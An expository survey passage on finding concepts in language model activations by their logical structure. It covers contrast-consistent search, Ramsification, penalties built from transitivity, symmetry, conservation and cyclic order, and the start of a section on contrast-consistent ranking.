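# Finding concepts other than truth in language models by their logical structure: rankings, transitivity and related constraints

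## What does it mean to find a concept by its logical structure?

Finding a concept by its logical structure is a technique in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. A researcher writes down rules that the concept has to obey, then searches inside a language model for a quantity that obeys them, without using examples marked with the right answer. Most of the work so far concerns truth, which obeys the simple rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Other concepts obey rules too. For example, if a whale is larger than a horse and a horse is larger than a mouse, then a whale is larger than a mouse, and a mouse is not larger than a whale.

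### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token. These vectors, called activations, typically have thousands of entries, and the entries aren't labeled with what they represent.

Researchers read a model's activations with probes, which are small functions that take the activations for a text and return a value, such as the probability that a film review is favourable. Most probes are linear, meaning that they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the sum measures how far along that direction a text lies. If favourable reviews land at one end and unfavourable ones at the other, the activations contain information about sentiment that is easy to extract.

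The usual way to find the weights is supervised learning. Someone labels a few thousand reviews, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the probe reproduces the labels. This works well where good labels exist. But labels record what the labeller believes, which may differ from what the model represents, and questions that nobody can answer have no labels. Unsupervised probing uses no labels. Its advantage, according to *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025), is that it does not assume that the model's truth values agree with human ones. But activation space contains infinitely many directions, so unsupervised probing needs another way to choose one.

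### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses logic to pick out a concept. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question in a list into a contrast pair, two prompts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Any two mutually exclusive answers will do, so the prompts about a film review can end in "positive" and "negative". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and records the activations at the last token of each.

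The two prompts now differ in two conspicuous ways. One ends in "Yes" and the other in "No"; one is true and the other false. CCS is after the truth, so Burns and colleagues first remove the effect of the last word. They average the activations of all the "Yes" prompts and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same separately for the "No" prompts. Both groups end up centred on zero, and whatever the "Yes" prompts had in common is gone. (They also rescale the vectors, which matters less.)

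The probe then converts each normalised vector φ into a probability, p = σ(θ·φ + b), where θ holds the weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Write p⁺ for the probability that the "Yes" prompt is true and p⁻ for the "No" prompt. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two terms, averaged over all the pairs:

- consistency term = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²
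- confidence term = (min(p⁺, p⁻))²

The consistency term is zero exactly when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it has a degenerate solution, since a probe that outputs 0.5 for every prompt satisfies it perfectly and tracks nothing. The confidence term penalises that indecision, because it vanishes only if one of the two probabilities is zero. It has a degenerate solution of its own, a probe that outputs zero for everything, and there the consistency term steps in. Here is the arithmetic for a single question, with five possible probes:

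| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The normalisation is necessary because, without it, a probe could minimise the loss while ignoring the question. Suppose a probe outputs 1 for every prompt ending in "Yes" and 0 for every prompt ending in "No". Its two probabilities always add up to 1 and are never near 0.5, so its loss under the same formulas is zero, even though it answers "Yes" to every question.

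Subtracting the averages can also remove the information about truth. If "Yes" were the right answer to every question in the training set, every "Yes" prompt would be true and every "No" prompt false, so the subtraction would remove the difference between true and false along with the difference in the last word. Burns and colleagues avoided this by balancing their datasets, but real data may be unbalanced. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) give the example of a search for malicious code, where most of the available samples will be harmless.

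To answer a question after training, CCS averages its two estimates, ½(p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)), and checks whether the result exceeds 0.5. Training does not determine whether a result above 0.5 means "Yes" or "No", because the first two rows of the table give opposite answers and have the same loss. An unsupervised probe can therefore sort statements into two groups without showing which group is the true one, a problem called direction ambiguity. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both readings and kept whichever scored higher, which requires labels.

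They also describe a way to tell, at least in principle, which of the probe's two groups holds the true statements without using labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "cats are reptiles" in different groups. One must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false sentence, and the group the probe puts that sentence in is the false group. This method depends on the model handling such compound sentences properly.

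### How well it worked, and why

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, ranging from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a supervised probe reached 83.7%. These averages leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. When the prompt began with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

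Most of CCS's accuracy seems to come from the contrast pairs and the normalisation rather than the logic. The same paper reports a simpler method that drops the two-term loss. It takes the difference between the two normalised vectors in each pair and uses the direction along which those differences vary most. This method scored 70.1%, about one point below CCS.

Schouten and Bloem later tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately on a newer model, Llama-2-7b, using five datasets where CCS does well (87% to 100%). Probes trained on the confidence term alone still reached 81% to 100%. Probes trained on the consistency term alone, which encodes the logic of negation, reached only 60% to 70%. Schouten and Bloem's explanation is that the consistency term is easy to satisfy in directions where the activations barely vary, because every output there is near 0.5 and any two such outputs add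 up to roughly 1. The confidence term moves the probe towards directions with a lot of variation, and in well-made contrast pairs, such a direction is often the one that separates the two answers.

CCS relies heavily on truth being salient, meaning that it accounts for much of the variation in activations. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that once normalisation has removed the "Yes"/"No" difference, the next most salient feature need not be knowledge. Schouten and Bloem found a case of this in COPA, a dataset of questions about everyday causes and effects, where CCS averaged 59% at best. They found that the direction that best satisfied the contrast tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. A second direction, which their method ranked lower, predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

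A search for truth that finds sentiment instead has failed, but the result also suggests a wider use for the method. Schouten and Bloem remark that one would expect the same consistency from any two-valued property, such as sentiment. Perhaps a search with the right rules could find sentiment deliberately.

### Searching for concepts by their shape

In February 2023 Hänni, writing on behalf of a team of six, proposed a systematic way to do this in *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The method treats a concept as a function that assigns a value to each input, and lists the relations those values must satisfy. Each relation becomes a loss term that is small when the relation holds. The method then searches the model's features, meaning quantities that can be computed simply from the activations, for whatever minimizes the total loss. CCS fits this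 method, with two relations: the value of a statement is minus the value of its negation, and both values lie close to one end of the scale or the other.

One of Hänni's examples, which doesn't involve truth, is testing whether a network trained to predict how a physical system evolves has learned about energy or momentum. Physicists call these conserved quantities because their totals stay fixed as an isolated system changes. The first relation is therefore that the value must not change from one moment to the next. A probe that always outputs 7 would satisfy this, so the second relation is that the value must differ between different states of the world. These relations play the same roles as the consistency and confidence terms in CCS. Hänni also notes that any weighted sum of conserved quantities is conserved, so the search might return a mixture of energy and momentum, and the relations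 would not favor the pure quantities over the mixture.

Supervised probing fits the same scheme, since each label is one more relation ("the value for this input is 1"). Hänni therefore places supervised and unsupervised probing on one scale, according to how much a researcher has to specify to identify the concept. If two short relations are enough, the concept must be very natural for the model. Finding a concept with thousands of labels is much weaker evidence that it is natural for the model.

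### Ramsification

Hänni compares the recipe to Ramsification, a procedure the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1929. It addresses a puzzle about scientific terms. Nobody can point at an electron, and the theory that explains what electrons are uses other terms, such as "charge", for things that are no easier to point at. Hänni illustrates this with a borrowed toy theory in which electrons have charge, things with charge tickle you, and electrons cause lightning.

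The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) describes the procedure as replacing each theoretical word with a variable, then stating that something exists to fill each variable. The toy theory becomes "there are properties X and Y such that things with X have Y, things with Y tickle you, and things with X cause lightning." In symbols, a theory T(electron, charge) turns into ∃X ∃Y T(X, Y). Words like "tickle" and "lightning" keep their everyday meaning and tie the theory to experience. An electron is then anything with the property that fills the place of X. In an earlier post, Hänni, Laurito and colleagues read CCS this way, as a circular definition of "true" and "false" in terms of each other. Such a definition becomes useful once there is somewhere to search for a pair of properties that fits it. The version in the later post also allows for error by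 picking the meanings that make the theory wrong in the fewest cases, which is what minimising a loss does.

The philosopher David Lewis took the strict view in 1970 that a theoretical term refers to nothing if several properties fit the theory that defines it. The corresponding standard for probes is identification, which requires the constraints to leave only one candidate concept, apart from stated ambiguities such as direction. This standard is hard to meet because contrived candidates are easy to build. For example, a property could match truth for questions about animals and falsehood for all other questions. A statement and its negation would still get opposite values, so the property would pass the CCS test as well as truth does. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the same holds for any way of answering the questions.

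Philosophers met this problem long before language models. One remedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia traces to Lewis and Gerhard Schurz among others, is to let the variables range only over natural kinds, the groupings found in nature. Hänni similarly proposes searching only a trained model's own features, in the hope of finding mostly reasonable concepts. This might work because a network that has learned to predict text has had to develop representations that help with prediction, and a property that flips its meaning outside the topic of animals would not help with that.

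Restricting the search to a model's features is a sensible bet, but it excludes less than it first appears to. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so in practice the search runs over a larger set, such as every direction in the activations of one layer. Hänni acknowledges that this set will almost always include directions that are not features. The restriction also doesn't exclude natural concepts that have the same logical structure as the target, such as the sentiment direction in COPA. The relations used in the search have to be specific enough to rule those out.

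Hänni's post was an invitation to do experiments, and the team had not yet run the new tests. Its other candidates included grammatical structure, a game-playing agent's evaluation of possible moves, and preferences between gambles. Later that year, *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) adapted CCS to put several items in order. An ordering is a promising place to look because it has to satisfy more constraints than the opposition between "Yes" and "No". Which concepts other than truth obey relations strict enough for this kind of search to find them, rather than another concept with the same structure?

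## Which logical properties do concepts other than truth have?

Many concepts obey rules that a person could write down without knowing any facts about the things those concepts describe. For example, if a zib is larger than a wug, then the wug is not larger than the zib, whatever zibs and wugs are. Only a few types of rule are common, and some exclude more possibilities than others. Each type leads to a penalty that a search can minimise, but each also has degenerate solutions, and concepts other than the one sought usually obey the same rule.

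### Scores and relations

Some rules concern a score s(x), a number that a probe assigns to a single item. Others concern a relation r(x, y), a value between 0 and 1 that gives the probability that x stands in the relation to y. A probe computes a score for a whale from the activations for a prompt about whales. It computes a relation from the activations for a prompt that mentions two animals, such as "A whale is larger than a horse".

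The distinction matters because comparisons computed from scores are always antisymmetric and transitive. The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability, p(A over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)). If the whale scores 3, the horse 2 and the mouse 0, then p(whale over horse) is 0.73 and p(horse over whale) is 0.27. These two values add up to 1 whatever the scores are, which makes the comparison antisymmetric. It is also transitive, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. Requiring a one-item probe to satisfy these two properties therefore excludes nothing, not even a probe for the alphabetical position of the animals' names.

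A probe that reads pairs of items can violate transitivity. It could rank the whale above the horse, the horse above the mouse and the mouse above the whale, so requiring transitivity rules out some of these probes. Scores for single items always give a transitive ranking, so the useful rules for them describe how the score changes, for example when time passes or when someone combines two items.

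### From a rule to a penalty

Training a probe requires a loss that changes smoothly with the probe's weights, whereas a logical rule is either broken or not. The usual solution is to replace each statement with a probability, "not" with subtraction from 1, and "and" with multiplication. Transitivity forbids one combination: A is above B, B is above C, and yet A is not above C. Its penalty is

p(A over B) × p(B over C) × (1 − p(A over C))

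Suppose a probe assigns probabilities of 0.9 to whale over horse, 0.8 to horse over mouse and only 0.3 to whale over mouse. The penalty is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.504. If training raises the last probability to 0.95, the penalty drops to 0.036.

Hänni suggests treating transitivity like other rules of inference, as a claim that at least one of several statements is false, but adds that there are several ways to write this for in-between values and no obvious way to choose. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, list three translations from fuzzy logic. In the one they use, "if X then Y" is true to the degree min(1, y/x), where x and y are the probabilities of X and Y. Taking the negative logarithm gives a different penalty for transitivity:

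max(0, log p(A over B) + log p(B over C) − log p(A over C))

For the three animals this is log(0.72/0.3), or about 0.88. The two penalties differ when all three probabilities are 0.5. The product is then 0.125, so training still pushes the probabilities away from 0.5, whereas the logarithmic penalty is already zero.

In both versions, a rule of the form "if X then Y" holds trivially wherever X is false, so a model can satisfy it by never asserting X. This happened in Li and colleagues' experiments, which trained models to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). If P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P must contradict Z. One of their models broke this rule in 1.8% of all test triples, and in 49.6% of the triples where its own answers met the rule's condition. After training with penalties for violating transitivity and symmetry, the first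 figure fell to 0.2% but the second only fell to 46.5%, so the model broke the rule less often mainly because it met the condition less often. Li and colleagues add that without any labels, the penalties can push every prediction towards "neutral".

### Strict orders and comparatives

A relation is a strict order if it satisfies transitivity and antisymmetry of comparison, which logicians usually call asymmetry. "Larger than", "older than" and most other comparatives are strict orders. "Beats" in rock, paper, scissors is antisymmetric but not transitive, since rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock.

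If there are no ties, exactly one of "A over B" and "B over A" holds. This gives the same consistency term as negation does in CCS, (p(A over B) + p(B over A) − 1)². It also has the same degenerate solution, 0.5 for every pair, which a confidence term removes. Antisymmetry is a very weak constraint on its own because, for any function g of two items, g(A, B) − g(B, A) changes sign when A and B are swapped.

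Comparatives also come in converse pairs. "An ant is larger than a bee" and "a bee is smaller than an ant" mean the same thing, so a probe should give them the same value. The penalty for a difference is (larger(A, B) − smaller(B, A))². A constant probe satisfies this rule, but the rule excludes probes that ignore the adjective. For example, a probe that checks whether the first animal comes earlier in the alphabet would accept the first sentence and reject the second.

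Every ranking of the items satisfies antisymmetry and transitivity, including the reverse of the intended one, so these rules can't distinguish size from weight or lifespan. Only the wording of the prompts can. A probe that tracks whether "A whale is larger than a horse" is true also satisfies these rules, because it gives the same answers on such prompts as a probe that tracks size.

CCR applies rules like these to whole lists of items, while Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested antisymmetry on single comparisons. Their method searches for labels rather than a direction in the activations. It favours labels that the model can predict from one another, and adds the rule that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. One task was to pick the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies. Without the rule, the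 search almost always gave every comparison the same label. With it, accuracy reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on human labels and 53.0% for CCS at its best layer.

Wen and colleagues attribute most of the method's success to the labels predicting one another, and think the rule mainly prevents collapse. They also tested the method on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. This preference is as antisymmetric as any other, but the method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is unrelated to a language model's concept of a good poem.

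### Symmetric relations

A relation is symmetric if it holds in both directions or in neither, as with "is married to" and "is near". The penalty for a probe r is (r(A, B) − r(B, A))². It is zero for any probe that ignores the order of the two items, such as one that gives every pair the same value or one that measures the items' combined weight. The penalty also can't distinguish the intended relation from other symmetric relations, such as "has met" and "resembles". Symmetry is as weak a constraint as antisymmetry, since g(A, B) + g(B, A) is symmetric for every function g.

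An extra rule sometimes helps identify a relation. Where the law allows one spouse at a time, the values r(A, x) for "A is married to x" should add up to no more than 1 across all other people x. "Is near" breaks this rule because a town can be near many others.

Contradiction is symmetric, meaning that if P contradicts H, then H contradicts P. Li and colleagues therefore penalised the absolute difference between the log probabilities of these two contradictions. Before this training, when a model predicted a contradiction for two sentences in one order, it had about a 60% chance of giving an inconsistent answer for the other order. In a test with 100,000 pairs, training with the symmetry and transitivity penalties cut inconsistent pairs from about 16,100 to 1,300. It also cut predicted contradictions from 18,679 to 4,685. That may be reasonable, since Li and colleagues paired sentences at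 random within a topic and most such pairs are neutral, but it also brings the model closer to the degenerate solution.

These penalties acted on the model's answers. There appears to be no published attempt to find a symmetric relation, such as marriage, in a language model's activations without using labels.

### Equivalence relations

An equivalence relation, such as "has the same colour as", is symmetric and transitive, and every item stands in it to itself. A probe that reads pairs therefore needs the penalties for symmetry and transitivity, plus (1 − r(A, A))². An equivalence relation divides items into groups that don't overlap, called a partition, and every partition defines an equivalence relation. The two degenerate solutions put everything into one group or each item into its own group. Every other partition also satisfies the constraints, so a probe meant to find "has the same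 colour as" could instead find "has the same shape as" or the finer "has the same shade as".

In practice it is easier to start by collecting groups of items that share the target property and little else, then look for a function of the activations that is constant within each group and varies between groups. Hänni and colleagues call these groups symmetry sets, by analogy with contrast pairs. The researcher has to know which items belong together, but doesn't have to name what they have in common.

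Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues did this for sentence structure in *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations* (2020), two years before CCS. They took 150,000 sentences from Wikipedia and had the language model BERT replace the content words one at a time, leaving words such as "when" and "a" in place. This gave six variants of each sentence, with different meanings but mostly the same grammar. Another language model, ELMo, computes 2,048 numbers for each word, and they trained a linear map f to reduce these to 75.

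The training compares pairs of words. The difference f(x) − f(y) represents how words x and y relate within their sentence. Each step uses an anchor pair from one sentence, a positive pair from the same positions in a variant, and a negative pair from an unrelated group. The negative is the closest such pair to the anchor in the current batch, which makes the task hard. With d for the distance between two differences (based on the angle between them), the loss is

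e^d(anchor, positive) / (e^d(anchor, positive) + e^d(anchor, negative))

The loss falls as the positive pair moves towards the anchor and the negative pair moves away. If the map treated all pairs alike, the two distances would be equal and the loss would stay at one half, so the negative pairs serve the same purpose as a confidence term.

To test the map, Ravfogel and colleagues took words from new sentences and looked up each word's nearest neighbour. The map raised the share of neighbours with the same grammatical role, such as subject or object, from 58.0% to 69.9%, and lowered the share that were the same word from 73.6% to 28.4%. A map trained in the same way on an ELMo with random weights reached 46.1% for grammatical role, so the result depends on what ELMo had learned.

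They also trained grammar parsers on a few hundred labelled sentences. Parsers using the 75 numbers did better than parsers using ELMo's full output, while parsers using the 75 directions with the most variation did considerably worse. Using the rule therefore captured information that choosing directions by variation would have missed, unlike in CCS, where variation explained most of the accuracy. However, the variants share their length and small words as well as their grammar, so a map that tracks a word's position in the sentence would also satisfy the loss fairly well.

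Physicists have used the same structure. *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks to detect whether two observations were of the same particle or the same event. It then recovered known formulas, including the one for angular momentum, from the networks' intermediate values.

### Conserved quantities

Hänni's two rules for a conserved quantity, constancy over time and variation between states, apply to a one-item score. Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, write the same two rules as a loss:

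average of (s(x at t+1) − s(x at t))² + λ × max(0, ε − variance of s across starting states)

The second term penalises a score that gives every starting state nearly the same value, and λ sets its weight. They trained networks on the positions and velocities of a projectile, a pendulum and a mass on a spring, then compared the learned score with the energy using R², which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. R² was 0.711 for the projectile, 0.0006 for the pendulum and 0.0002 for the spring. When a third term pulled the score towards the true energy at the start of each run, R² was at least 0.996 for all three.

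Bukowski and colleagues conclude that too many scores satisfy the rule. If energy is conserved, so is any function of it, such as its square. Some systems also have several independent conserved quantities. *KAN 2.0* (2024) gives the example of an object oscillating in two dimensions, which has three. The loss used by Bukowski and colleagues may also penalize quantities that aren't conserved too little, because it only compares states 0.005 seconds apart, and a smooth function changes little in that time whether or not it is conserved.

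Hänni's team proposed searching for conserved quantities inside a model that predicts physics, and a simple version of that search now exists. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) trained the network DreamerV3 on videos of a swinging pendulum, without giving it any information about physics. Bao then froze the network, measured its activations along the 12 directions in which they varied most, and considered all polynomials up to degree 4 in those 12 measurements. From these, Bao looked for the polynomial with the lowest ratio of variance within a run to variance overall. This rules out constants, which have no variance at all. A second criterion, taken from the mathematics of mechanics, helps to distinguish energy from functions of energy, such as its square.

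In three separately trained networks, the winning polynomial's correlation with energy was 0.967 to 0.975. The ratio accounted for most of this result, since using it without the second criterion gave an average correlation of 0.950. Bao measured variance over whole runs and allowed only polynomials, which may explain why this search succeeded without labels where the one by Bukowski and colleagues failed.

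The correlation doesn't prove much by itself, because the same search on six untrained networks gave correlations from 0.17 to 0.91. A pendulum has essentially one conserved quantity, its energy, so any network that preserves the pendulum's position and speed in some form also contains its energy. Better evidence comes from networks trained on a pendulum with friction, which loses energy. In those networks, the search found nothing that stayed constant, and the correlations were below 0.1.

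A model may contain a conserved quantity without using it. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state. A supervised probe recovered the energy with an R² of 1.00, but overwriting the energy direction with the value from a different state left the prediction essentially unchanged. Bao did find a modest effect in DreamerV3. When the model predicts many steps ahead without seeing new frames, the recovered quantity drifts, and pushing it back to its starting value reduced the prediction error by about 3%. Random constraints of the same kind usually made the error much larger, though in one of the three networks a few of them reduced it more than this correction did.

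Another way to find conserved quantities is through symmetries, which are changes that leave the laws of motion the same. A theorem by Emmy Noether links the two, and Hänni wondered whether a search could use this. *Interpretable Conservation Law Estimation by Deriving the Symmetries of Dynamics* (Mototake, 2020) had already inferred conservation laws from the symmetries of trained networks.

For language models, the nearest equivalent of conservation is that a text's subject changes more slowly than its words. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this idea to sparse autoencoders, which express each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For 20% of the features, they added a loss that favours similar values on neighbouring tokens and dissimilar values on tokens from other texts. The comparison with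 other texts prevents the features from becoming constant. On two small models, Pythia-160m and Gemma2-2b, these features grouped tokens by topic and source passage, while the remaining features grouped them by part of speech.

This rule selects a family of features rather than a single concept, because a text's language, author and style are as steady as its topic. The 20% share is also a guess. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that learns how long each feature should persist.

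### Quantities that grow or add up

Some quantities never decrease, such as a person's age or the distance a car has travelled. The penalty max(0, s(earlier) − s(later))² penalises a score s for decreasing over time. A constant score satisfies this constraint, as does a score that tracks any other accumulating quantity, so the constraint can't distinguish a car's age from its mileage or the wear on its engine. Requiring the score to increase at least sometimes rules out constant scores and fixes the score's direction, because the order of events is known.

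Other quantities add up when you combine two things. Two bags together weigh as much as the first plus the second, so the penalty is (s(A and B together) − s(A) − s(B))². This stricter rule excludes temperature, because mixing two cups of water at 30 °C doesn't produce water at 60 °C, and it excludes every constant except zero. But it can't distinguish weight from price, the number of atoms, or a weighted sum of these, and it doesn't determine the unit of measurement. If the quantity is never negative, the whole must score at least as high as each part, which again determines the direction.

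The probabilities of all the possible cases must also add up to 1. Hänni and colleagues proposed using this constraint to replace the confidence term in CCS, which pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1 even when the model is unsure. They take two statements, such as "2+2=4" and "cats are mammals", and form the four combinations in which each is either true or false. A probe that always outputs 0.5 fails because its four probabilities add up to 2. However, a probe could still pass by outputting 0.5 for single statements and 0.25 for combinations of two, which only requires detecting the word "and".

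When items are compared by ratio, the ratio of A to C should equal the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C. *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees* (Greco, Siraj and Lundy) describes how decision analysts use this rule to check people's judgements. If a car buyer considers price twice as important as speed, and speed three times as important as looks, then price should be six times as important as looks. An answer of three would preserve the order but break the rule. The penalty for a probe would be (log r(A, C) − log r(A, B) − log r(B, C))², where r is now a ratio instead of a probability. A probe could avoid the penalty trivially by giving every pair a ratio of 1. It could also avoid it by measuring a power of the intended quantity, because if the ratios of the sides of squares multiply correctly, so do the ratios of their areas.

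No one appears to have published a label-free search for a growing or additive quantity in a language model's activations, apart from work on probability.

### Cyclic order

The days of the week have a cyclic order, with no first or last member. This order is a relation among three days. For example, starting from Monday, one reaches Wednesday before Friday. If A, B and C are in cyclic order, then so are B, C and A, but A, C and B are not. "Comes before" is not a strict order on the days, because following them around the week would put Monday before itself.

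A single number can't represent the cycle of weekdays without a jump somewhere, so the probe needs two numbers for each day, which place it on a circle. Moving to the next day should turn the point by a seventh of a full circle, about 51.4 degrees. The penalty is the squared distance between tomorrow's point and today's point once it has been turned by that angle. The penalty is also zero if every day sits at the centre of the circle, so a second term has to keep the points away from the centre.

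The rule doesn't fix a starting point, so it can't distinguish a month's place in the calendar year from its place in the school year. For days of the week, if the researcher requires only that seven equal steps lead back to the start, the rule doesn't fix the size of the step either. Steps of two sevenths of the circle also give each day its own position, but the order around the circle becomes Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday.

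Hänni and colleagues proposed a search of this kind in an image classifier. They would show the classifier rotated copies of a picture and look for features that rotate by the same angle. There seems to be no published result from such a search. Researchers have found circular arrangements of days and months in language models, but by other methods.

### Partial orders and trees

In a partial order, some items are not comparable. A corgi is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal, but neither a corgi nor an oak is a kind of the other. Transitivity still holds, but antisymmetry becomes weaker because p(A over B) and p(B over A) may now both be zero. The penalty therefore applies only when they add up to more than 1. This allows a new degenerate solution in which nothing is a kind of anything. "Part of" and "located in" satisfy the same constraints, so a search for "kind of" could find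 them instead. For example, a finger is part of a hand and a hand is part of a body, so a finger is part of a body.

A tree is a partial order in which any two items above the same item are comparable. Kinds don't always form a tree, since a guide dog is both a dog and a working animal. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) therefore defines a hierarchy of concepts so that a concept can have several parents.

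Recent work builds the hierarchy of kinds and sub-kinds into sparse autoencoders. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), a feature for a specific concept can be active only when the feature for the general concept is also active, so activations that encode "corgi" must also encode "dog". This rule is too weak to identify kinds and sub-kinds, because a feature that is active on nearly every input would count as the parent of almost everything. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports that pairs of features that satisfy the rule are often unrelated in meaning, and adds a condition on how parent and child features jointly reconstruct the activations. Both methods organise a whole dictionary of features rather than searching for the relation "is a kind of" itself.

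The grammar of a sentence also forms a tree, in which each word depends on another. A supervised method finds a linear map under which distances between words match their distances in a tree drawn by linguists. Hänni and colleagues suggested searching for the map and the best-fitting tree together, without using the linguists' trees. They had not tried this, and it seems no one has since.

### The structures compared

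In the table, s is a one-item score, while p and r are values for pairs.

| Structure and example | Probe reads | Penalty | Degenerate solution | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order: larger than | Two items | (p(A over B) + p(B over A) − 1)² and p(A over B) × p(B over C) × (1 − p(A over C)) | 0.5 for every pair, if antisymmetry is the only rule | Older than |
| Converses: larger, smaller | Two items | (larger(A, B) − smaller(B, A))² | Same value for every pair | Heavier, lighter |
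| Symmetric: married to | Two items | (r(A, B) − r(B, A))² | Same value for every pair | Has met |
| Equivalence: same colour as | Two items, or one item with known groups | Symmetry, transitivity and (1 − r(A, A))² | One group for everything, or one for each item | Same shape as |
| Conserved: energy | One item over time | Variance within a run ÷ total variance | Constant score, unless the loss requires variation | Energy squared |
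| Growing: age | One item over time | max(0, s(earlier) − s(later))² | Constant score | Mileage |
| Additive: weight | Single items and combinations | (s(A and B together) − s(A) − s(B))² | Zero for everything | Price |
| Ratio: times as important as | Two items | (log r(A, C) − log r(A, B) − log r(B, C))² | 1 for every pair | The same ratios squared |
| Cyclic: days of the week | One item, as a point on a circle | Squared distance between the next item's point and the turned point | Every point at the centre | Same circle, different start |
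| Partial order: kind of | Two items | max(0, p(A over B) + p(B over A) − 1)² and transitivity | No item above any other | Part of |

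## How does contrast-consistent ranking work?

Contrast-consistent ranking (CCR) trains a linear probe to rank a list of items, such as countries by size, without labels for the correct order. Niklas Stoehr and four colleagues at ETH Zürich and Bloomberg introduced it in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, released in 2023 and published at EACL in 2024. They start from CCS and change first the prompt, then the loss, and finally the form of the probe.

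### Contradictions in prompted rankings

Stoehr and colleagues tried three ways of asking a language model for a ranking. In the first, they asked about two items at a time and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. In the second, they asked for a score from 0 to 10 for each item. In the third, they showed the model the whole list, had it pick the item that ranks first, removed that item and repeated until the list was empty.

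Each way of prompting the models needed corrections. In the pairwise version, the models tended to give whichever answer was more common in their training text, so Stoehr and colleagues subtracted each answer's average score over all the pairs. With whole lists, the result depended on the order of the options in the prompt, so they shuffled the options and asked several times. They found that prompting often gave inconsistent rankings even after these corrections.

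Contradictions are easiest to see in pairwise answers. A model may answer that A is larger than B, B is larger than C, and C is larger than A. Statisticians call this a circular triad, and no ranking agrees with all three answers. Answering the three questions by coin flip produces a circular triad a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) counted circular triads in the answers of three small models, which compared pairs of households in need of housing and pairs of patients in an emergency department. The share of circular triads stayed roughly constant as the lists grew. If a model had a fixed score for each case and made mistakes mainly between close ones, we would expect the share to shrink, because most cases in a long list are far apart. Any ranking built from such answers depends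 partly on how the researcher resolves the contradictions.

Larger models also give inconsistent judgments. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had models judge which of two long answers to a question was better, and found circular judgments at a rate of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

Random mistakes could explain some of this, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, therefore asked seven open-weight models each question many times. Suppose a model picks A over B at least half of the time, and B over C at least half of the time. If it has a single ranking and makes random mistakes, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models fell short of this by more than chance would explain, even when the wording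 and the order of the options stayed fixed.

The size of the problem varies a lot, however. When models were asked which of two US cities has more people, the average excess shortfall in probability was 0.0633 for OLMo 3 7B but only 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B. So at least one recent model hardly needs a remedy for familiar facts. The case for a remedy is stronger when models make judgments, such as which joke is funnier.

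### Two kinds of prompt

CCR reads the model's activations instead of its answers. It can use either of two prompts. The pairwise prompt is a question such as "Is Russia more in terms of size than Brazil?", followed by "Yes" in one copy and "No" in the other. The two copies form a contrast pair, as in CCS, and the probe reads the last layer's activations at the final word.

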